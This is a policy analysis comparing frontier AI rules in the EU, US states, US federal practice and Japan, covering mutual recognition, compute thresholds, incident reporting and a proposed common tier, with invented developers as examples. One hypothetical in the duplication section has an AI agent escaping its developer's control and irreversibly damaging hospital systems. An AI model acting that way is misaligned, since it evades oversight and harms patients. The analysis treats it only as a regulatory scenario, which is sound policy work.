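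The memorandum gives the two countries' testing institutes, CAISI and Japan's AI Safety Institute, a "shared mission to promote AI innovation". They are to work on best practices for measuring AI, on industry standards and on understanding advanced models. Better measurement could eventually make their tests comparable. However, the stated purpose is to get more people to use AI, and the memorandum does not provide for joint tests of dangerous abilities. The White House's *The United States Signs Technology Prosperity Deals with Japan and Korea* (2025) lists coordinated AI exports first among the benefits.

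The promise on exports proved weak. Less than eight months after the signing, the US Commerce Department required licences for foreign use of two Anthropic models, with no exception for Japan.

### How mutual recognition works

Under a mutual recognition agreement, a certificate from one country counts in another. The EU and the United States signed one in 1998, which covers radio and telecommunications equipment, among other products. The EU's agreement with Japan took effect in 2002 and covers similar equipment, electrical products, medicines and laboratory work on chemicals. For a German company that wants to sell a wireless router in the United States, the process works roughly like this:

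1. The two governments list the products covered and the rules that apply to each on either side.
2. A German authority names a German assessment body that is competent to test routers against American rules.
3. The American regulator accepts this body, or objects if it doubts the body's competence.
4. The body tests the router and certifies that it meets the American rules.
5. The American regulator accepts the certificate without a second test.

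Each side keeps its own rules. A router must still meet European requirements before a company can sell it in Germany, although one laboratory may be able to run the tests for both sides.

Regulators can take a long time to trust each other's assessors. The annexes on electrical safety and medical devices in the 1998 US-EU agreement never came into full use. The two sides had to rewrite the annex on medicines in 2017, and the US Food and Drug Administration did not finish approving the inspectorates of all EU countries until 2019, 21 years after the signing.

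Governments sometimes choose a simpler, one-way arrangement. In 2025 Japan agreed to accept cars that meet American safety rules without further testing, according to The Dallas Express. Under mutual recognition, assessors would have tested the cars against Japanese rules.

The EU and Japan are also extending recognition to digital products. They are trying to align Japan's security scheme for connected devices with the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, and they have successfully tested digital student records that both sides can verify. Both are easier cases than frontier AI because it is fairly clear whether a device meets a password requirement or whether a signature is valid.

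### What frontier AI would need first

| Requirement | Wireless routers | Frontier AI in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A legal duty to have an assessment | On both sides | In the EU, and in Illinois from 2028 |
| Accredited assessors | Authorities check each body's competence | Developers mostly choose their own evaluators |
| Comparable tests | Published limits and measuring methods | Methods differ, and some US tests are classified |
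| Protected channels for reports | A certificate is usually enough | Regulators would need confidential details |

The biggest obstacle to mutual recognition is that US federal law does not require an assessment of frontier models, so a federal agency has no requirement that a European certificate could satisfy. US states cannot sign treaties, and the audit required in Illinois would not be equivalent to the European evaluation because it examines a developer's compliance rather than its models' capabilities.

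Accreditation means that an independent body has checked an assessor's competence. Few private firms can evaluate frontier models, so the agreement on medicines is a better guide for AI than the one on routers. Under the medicines agreement, each side's government inspectors visit factories, and the other side relies on their reports. CAISI, the AI Office and Japan's institute could fill the same role for AI until private assessors are ready.

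The US, the EU and Japan would first have to agree on methods and on tests they can share. A Japanese evaluator cannot certify that a model falls below the US National Security Agency's cyber threshold while that threshold is classified.

To share confidential reports, the sender must have legal permission, and the recipient must be legally able to keep them secret and use them only for agreed purposes. California, for instance, exempts developers' incident reports from its public records law, but that exemption does not protect copies held in Japan. Medicines regulation again offers a precedent, as the EU and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) signed a commitment in 2017 that lets the FDA share inspection reports containing trade secrets with the EU.

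A protected channel would be the best place to start because it does not require common tests or even similar laws. If a developer told the AI Office that someone had stolen a model's weights, the office could use the channel to warn Japan the same day. Japanese officials could then demand details from the company under Japan's planned amendment.

### Whether pairs of governments work better

The Trade and Technology Council's record partly supports the argument that bilateral bodies work quickly. Its experts produced their list of terms about six months after the roadmap. But when the meetings stopped, 16 months after the roadmap, their work on tests had produced only plans and a dialogue.

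Security is a stronger argument for bilateral councils. The United States is more likely to explain a classified cyber test to one trusted ally than to the whole G20. Since 2007 it has had agreements with both the EU and Japan to protect certain shared classified information, though these do not oblige it to share any.

Two governments can also bargain with each other. The EU controls access to a large market, and the United States controls exports of advanced chips and, as the Anthropic case showed, of models. Japan has less to offer on its own, so it has a reason to work with the EU first. An agreement between Japan and the EU would still depend on American developers, because Japanese and European assessors would need access to models that companies in California control.

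Bilateral agreements also leave other governments out. The US-Japan memorandum promotes a "Japan and U.S.-led AI technology ecosystem", in which the EU has no say. Three governments need three bilateral agreements to connect every pair, but six need 15. It would be more sensible for two governments to write an agreement that a third can join on the same terms.

The councils' greatest weakness is that they depend on political relations. One of the Trade and Technology Council's working groups dealt with export controls, and by April 2024 the United States had expanded its licence exceptions for EU countries. That group would have been the obvious place to discuss the June 2026 controls on Anthropic's models, but the ministers had not met for two years. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen instead called at a G7 summit on 17 June for the two sides to be "strong partners in AI" (Hürriyet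 Daily News, *EU chief says Europe, US need to be 'strong partners in AI'*).

In *The EU and US Can’t Agree on Tech — or Trust*, Scott (2026) argues that the two sides are gradually moving closer on AI governance even as trust declines. For many European officials, the turning point in trust was unrelated to technology: the White House's attempt to annex Greenland in early 2026.

### AI rules in trade negotiations

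Trade talks in 2025 and 2026 clearly touched the EU's digital rules, but there is much less evidence that they affected its rules for frontier AI. The EU and the United States agreed a tariff deal on 27 July 2025 and published a joint statement on 21 August, committing to address "unjustified digital trade barriers" (quoted in Quartz's *Trump is jeopardizing his trade deal with the European Union*). That phrase is broad enough to include the AI Act. Soon afterwards, Trump threatened extra tariffs and limits on chip exports for countries whose digital rules harm American technology companies (Euronews, 2025). European AI developers depend on those chips.

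On 24 November 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and Trade Representative Jamieson Greer met EU trade ministers in Brussels. They wanted the EU to rethink its digital rules in return for lower steel tariffs, according to eNCA's *US tells EU to rethink tech rules to secure lower steel duties*. Virkkunen also attended, Eunews (2025) reported. The Commission had proposed simplifying its digital laws, including the AI Act, the week before.

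The timing is only weak evidence of a deal, although it looks suspicious. European companies had asked for a pause in the AI Act that July, so the Commission had its own reasons to simplify the law, and the final amendment left the systemic-risk tier unchanged. Šefčovič publicly refused to trade away EU laws in December 2025 and April 2026, and the steel tariffs stayed at 50%.

American complaints have mostly concerned two other laws, the Digital Services Act on illegal content and the Digital Markets Act on competition. *US lawmakers press Trump to open trade probe into EU tech rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that members of Congress named both laws in July 2026 when they asked for a formal trade investigation. Trump then said the United States would investigate the EU over fines on technology companies that he considered unfair (CBS News, *Trump says U.S. will investigate EU trade practices*,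 2026). The Commission nevertheless gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August, as scheduled.

Trump objected to fines on American companies, so a large fine on OpenAI or Anthropic under the AI Act could bring that law into the dispute. In November 2026, the United States also proposed new tariffs on 14 economies, including the EU and Japan, over manufacturing overcapacity (Stan, 2026, *US proposes new tariffs on 14 partners, including China and the EU*). Any agreement on AI testing would be safer if the testing institutes managed it, with its own notice period, than if it were a chapter of a trade deal that either side might suspend over steel.

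## The same developers under each regime, and a common set of tiers

The three governments have not aligned their rules, so a developer that sells its models worldwide has to work out its position under each regime separately.

| | EU | State laws (California, New York, Illinois) | US federal practice | Japan's November 2026 outline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers in the tier | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Developers of frontier models, with heavier duties above $500 million in revenue | Companies that agree to join, or whose models officials single out | Providers of highly capable AI services |
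| Measurement | More than 10^25 FLOP, or designation | More than 10^26 FLOP | Classified cyber tests, otherwise no published test | Ability to play a central part in grave harm, and use in Japan (no figures yet) |
| Harms | Weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, manipulation, harm to rights | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from one incident | Mainly cyberattacks and other threats to national security | Cyberattacks, terrorism, unexpected behaviour that seriously disrupts society |
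| Main duties | Evaluate models, reduce risks, report incidents, keep models secure | Publish a safety framework and model reports, report incidents | Voluntary testing, auditors and internal controls | Take safety measures, report grave harm, obey orders |
| First incident report | 2 to 15 days | 15 days in California, 72 hours elsewhere, 24 hours if lives are in danger | No published deadline | Not set |
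| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation, or $3 million for repeats outside California | None for staying out | Not set |
| Foreign firms | Included if they offer the model in the EU | Included if they meet the tests | Free to join | Included if enough people in Japan use the service |

The table's EU incident deadlines come from the voluntary Code of Practice. The states' authority over foreign firms is less certain than the table suggests. New York's law applies to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating" in the state, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. California's definitions do not mention location, so a foreign developer with no business there could dispute whether the law applies to it.

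### Five invented developers

Suppose that New York's and Illinois's laws are in force and that Japan has enacted its outline unchanged. Five invented developers show how the regimes differ:

- **The large company** is American, has $10 billion in revenue and trained its model with 3 × 10^26 FLOP. It sells in all three markets.
- **The start-up** is also American. It used 2 × 10^26 FLOP, has $50 million in revenue and sells in the United States and the EU.
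- **The open-weight developer** is based outside all three jurisdictions. Its general-purpose model took only 4 × 10^24 FLOP but is very good at breaking into computers, and many people in Japan use it.
- **The Japanese company** used 3 × 10^25 FLOP and sells in Japan and the EU.
- **The fine-tuner** trains the large company's model further with 10^23 FLOP and sells the result.

| Developer | EU upper tier | State laws | US federal practice | Japan |
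|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large company | Yes, at 30 times the threshold | Yes, upper tier | Only if it joins or officials single out its model | Probably, if its model could cause grave harm |
| Start-up | Yes, at 20 times the threshold | Yes, lower tier | Only if it joins or officials single out its model | No, too few users |
| Open-weight developer | Only if the Commission designates the model | No, at a twenty-fifth of the threshold | Only if it asks for a review | Yes if it runs the service, unclear if people download the weights |
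| Japanese company | Yes, at three times the threshold | No | Only if it joins | Depends on what the model can do |
| Fine-tuner | No, too little compute | No, too little compute | Only if it joins | Unclear |

The start-up gets the most uneven treatment. Under the text of SB 53 in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), its low revenue exempts it from the heavier duties, while in the EU it has the same duties as the large company. Three per cent of its revenue is $1.5 million, so the higher fixed maximum of €15 million applies, roughly a third of its annual revenue. The Commission would be unlikely to impose the maximum on a small firm, but the firm's investors would notice the possibility.

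Of the duties certain to apply to the Japanese company, the EU's are the heaviest. Its model used three times the EU's compute threshold, but by late 2026 a model of that size could be well behind the frontier and might not meet Japan's test.

The open-weight developer might well be the most dangerous of the five, yet no regime automatically places it in an upper tier. The NSA's threshold is based on the ability that makes the model dangerous, but it applies only to developers that ask. California encourages but does not require developers to report incidents involving models below its threshold.

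In the EU, the fine-tuner would become the provider of a new model if it used a third of the original model's compute, or 10^26, which is also the American threshold. It used a thousandth of that. If the fine-tuner's training removes the model's refusals, the large company may have no control over the new version. SB 53 requires a developer to report incidents involving "its frontier models", and it is unclear whether the altered version still counts as the large company's.

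### If the large company never releases its model

If the large company used its model only internally, to write code and run experiments, most of California's duties would remain. In AGORA's copy of the law, the definition of a frontier developer does not depend on release, and catastrophic risk includes risk from the model's "development, storage, use, or deployment". The company's published framework and its regular summaries to the state would still have to cover internal use.

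The company would not have to publish a report on the model, because that duty begins when a developer makes the model available to a third party. Access given mainly for evaluation doesn't count, so the company could bring in outside testers without having to publish a report.

The law is much less clear elsewhere. Whether the EU's AI Act covers purely internal models is still disputed, although the Commission could more easily apply it to this model if the company sold another version from the same training run. Japan's duties apply to services, and a model without customers may not count as a service. No US federal rule would require the company to do anything.

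The EU therefore has the strictest rules for models on sale, and US states have the clearest rules for models kept inside the company. This difference matters because, as Brundage and colleagues point out, a model can cause harm without being released. A developer worried about European duties has some reason to keep its best model internal, where outsiders would learn least about it.

### Duplication, conflict and gaps

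The large company would face the most duplication. Suppose it learns at 9 a.m. on 1 March 2028 that one of its agents escaped its control and did irreversible damage to hospital systems in several countries. One patient has died, but the danger is over. The company would owe a first report to the EU's AI Office by 3 March, to New York's regulator and two Illinois agencies by 4 March, and to California by 16 March. The federal Super Intelligence Force also wants incident reports, and Japan's government would require a report if the harm in Japan was grave. The company could therefore be reporting one event to as many as seven recipients while the people who understand it best are still investigating.

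California law already contains a partial remedy. The state's Office of Emergency Services can designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident-reporting standards are roughly as strict as the state's, or stricter. A developer can then declare that it will follow the federal standard instead, and violating that standard would also violate California law. Because guidance qualifies, the Super Intelligence Force could make this possible by publishing suitable reporting rules, without waiting for Congress. But only federal documents qualify, so a report to EU or Japanese authorities would not count.

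True conflicts are rarer. A company can satisfy several reporting deadlines by meeting the shortest, and several record-keeping rules by keeping records for the longest required period. CSIS notes that the EU requires developers to keep documents for ten years, while other frameworks generally require the model's lifetime plus five years.

The most serious potential conflict is between American export controls and European testing. The licence requirement of June 2026 covered every foreign person. If the Commerce Department imposed it again, the large company would need an American licence before it could let the AI Office evaluate its model, and it could face a European penalty for refusing the evaluation. The only reason the two requirements did not conflict in 2026 is that the controls ended a month before the Commission's powers began.

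Secrecy could cause a milder conflict. A developer might have to describe a model's cyber abilities while federal agencies classify the results of their own tests. SB 53 allows redactions for national security, provided the developer explains in general terms what it removed and keeps the full text for five years. A European regulator would also need to accept that an American developer may be legally unable to hand over some of its evidence.

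Gaps are a bigger problem than either. Duplication wastes the time of companies that regulators already know about, but a developer in a gap may have no regulator watching it. No regime clearly places the fine-tuner in a tier, and its changes would be easy to copy. The open-weight developer would be in the same position if it had no Japanese users and the Commission did not designate its model.

### Whether companies move or delay releases

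None of the five developers would gain much by moving its headquarters, because the EU's rules and Japan's outline depend on where a developer offers its model. To escape the AI Act, the start-up would have to give up its European customers, which could be a rational choice for a company with $50 million in revenue. The large company would lose much more by leaving the European market.

Thresholds can also give a developer a reason to release a model sooner. If the start-up's revenue rose to $600 million in 2027, it would enter the states' upper tier on 1 January 2028, because the test uses the previous calendar year. It could leave the summary of its risk assessments out of a model's public report by releasing the model in December instead of January.

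Some evidence suggests that regulation affects where companies release models. Meta told Axios in July 2024 that it would withhold its next multimodal model from the EU, citing the unpredictable regulatory environment. However, its complaint was mainly about the rules on training with Europeans' data, not the AI Act's tiers. The best-documented disruptions of 2026 came from American officials, who caused Anthropic to take Fable 5 offline and asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to approved customers. Neither decision depended on a compute or revenue threshold.

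None of these cases shows that a tier caused a company to move or delay a release. A better test would compare European and American launch dates for models just above and just below 10^25 FLOP, before and after the EU's duties began in August 2025. Even that comparison would be difficult, because developers are reluctant to publish compute figures.

### Whether the regimes have converged

CSIS argues that frontier AI rules increasingly agree on how to govern a model but disagree on which models, companies and harms to cover. Four measures appear in all nine frameworks it compares: a safety framework, publication of that framework, risk assessment and risk mitigation.

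This describes the EU and the American states well. The large company could use much of the same material for both, as OpenAI does with its *Frontier Governance Framework*. But the regimes also differ in scope, so the start-up and the Japanese company are treated very differently depending on where they sell.

But six of the nine frameworks are American state bills, and none is Japanese. Japan's outline has no duty to publish a safety framework, and federal practice has no binding duties, so there is less agreement on method once both are included. Incident reporting is a better candidate for common ground. The EU and all three states require it, Japan plans to, and the Super Intelligence Force has asked for it. It is not among the four measures because two of the frameworks, the Seoul commitments and Anthropic's proposal, do not clearly include it.

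Agreement on which documents to require is also weak evidence of their quality. CSIS cites a rating by the nonprofit SaferAI in which no company scored above 34% for the maturity of its risk management. Two governments can both require a safety framework but accept very different levels of risk.

CSIS also thinks the American state and EU frameworks evolved together from late 2023 to 2025, rather than the states copying Brussels in an example of the "Brussels effect", the legal scholar Anu Bradford's term for the spread of EU rules beyond Europe. It attributes this to the many people who worked on both. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio supported California's SB 1047 and then chaired a working group on the EU's Code of Practice. Rishi Bommasani co-wrote the California report on frontier AI and was vice-chair of another of the Code's groups. The same few companies and campaign groups lobbied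 on both sides of the Atlantic.

The origin of the compute thresholds supports CSIS's account, since Biden's order came first. The overlap in people is weaker evidence, because it shows how ideas could have spread but not in which direction. CSIS also has a reason to play down European influence, because it wants the federal government to build on the state laws and not see them as imported EU rules.

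Some of the convergence since 2025 has come from copying California's law, not the EU's. When New York's legislators rewrote the RAISE Act to match California's law, they dropped a requirement that a model's training cost exceed $100 million, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*. Japan's working group cited the duties in both California and the EU as reasons for legislation, according to 日本時事新聞, but it copied neither threshold.

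The EU may have influenced companies more than legislators. OpenAI, for example, probably brought manipulation back into its risk assessments because of the EU's Code. Bradford's term "the Brussels effect" covers influence on companies too.

### A common scheme built from existing parts

The scheme below is an analysis, not an existing proposal. It combines parts that at least one jurisdiction uses or plans to use. It would settle only which models belong in a common upper tier, and each government would still decide which duties apply to that tier.

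1. **A compute filter.** A developer that plans to use more than 10^25 FLOP, counting all stages of training, notifies one participating authority. Crossing this line has only one other consequence, which is that the model must take the tests in step 2.
2. **A capability test.** A government institute runs agreed tests for cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and loss of control. The model enters the upper tier unless the evidence rules out a dangerous level of ability. The other authorities accept the result.
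3. **Designation.** Any authority can nominate a model below the filter, including a specialised biology model or a fine-tuned model with weakened safeguards. It must give reasons, and the developer has a short period to reply before the authorities decide.
4. **One incident form.** The developer sends a single form to one authority, which passes it to the others the same day.

Compute is suitable for the first step because its consequences are light. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must review the state's definitions every year. According to AGORA's text, it has to consider whether a developer can tell in advance that the law will apply, how simple the test is and whether outsiders can verify the answer. A compute test is simple and predictable, but outsiders can't easily verify the result, so authorities would still need a way to check the figures. The filter has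 no revenue test, because low revenue does not make a model safe.

The capability test depends on the institutes first agreeing on their methods, and its results should expire. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors state the assumptions behind their findings, and that the findings lapse when those assumptions no longer hold. A finding about one version would not then automatically cover a more capable successor. The institutes would also have to assess each version's safeguards separately, as with Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

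The incident form could start from the one in SB 53, which requires the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use. A shared form would add the model version, the countries affected and whether the danger continues. The report should be due within 24 hours if lives are at risk, two days if the incident has disrupted critical infrastructure and 72 hours otherwise, so that one filing meets the shortest deadline in each existing law. Developers would put trade secrets and details of attacks in a confidential annex.

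California would have to amend SB 53 to take full part. The law lets officials pass incident reports to the federal government and state bodies, but it does not list foreign regulators as recipients.

Under this scheme, the large company and the start-up would both take the tests, and a dangerous result would put either in the upper tier whatever its revenue. The Japanese company would also take the tests, but if its model proved ordinary, it would have no further duties under the common tier. Authorities could designate the open-weight developer's model and the fine-tuner's. Designation would come too late to prevent copying of weights already available for download, but it could still place duties on companies that host the model and on the developer's next release.

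### Costs and objections

The testing would need more staff than the institutes can easily spare. Suppose that 30 models a year pass the filter and each takes three evaluators four weeks. That is 360 weeks of work, or eight people working 45 weeks a year. If each model has five significant versions and the institutes repeat every test, they need 40 people, slightly more than the 36 in the AI Office's evaluation unit. These figures are illustrative, but they show that the rule for when to retest would largely determine how many staff the institutes need.

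If all three governments relied only on shared tests, they would all miss any dangerous ability those tests missed, whereas separate tests might catch it. Each institute should therefore keep some tests of its own and be able to reopen a finding.

The United States could object to foreign officials helping to classify American models. It would also have to share some of its knowledge of cyberattacks with many more people, which would make leaks more likely. This objection is serious, and it probably means the common tests could not include the NSA's best ones. American agencies could still use classified tests to nominate a model, but other governments would have to decide how far to trust a finding they could not check.

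The EU would mainly object that the scheme leaves out some harms. A model that is poor at hacking and biology can still manipulate or discriminate against millions of people, yet the scheme would release it from the common tier. The EU could keep its own systemic-risk tier for such harms, but then developers would not get a single answer across the three regimes, and the Japanese company might remain in the EU tier and gain little from the common result.

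Japan would worry about enforcing its rules against foreign companies, as its working group already does. A common tier would help with American and European developers, because their own governments could act on the same finding. It would help little with the open-weight developer, which is based outside all three jurisdictions and may have no office or assets in any of them.
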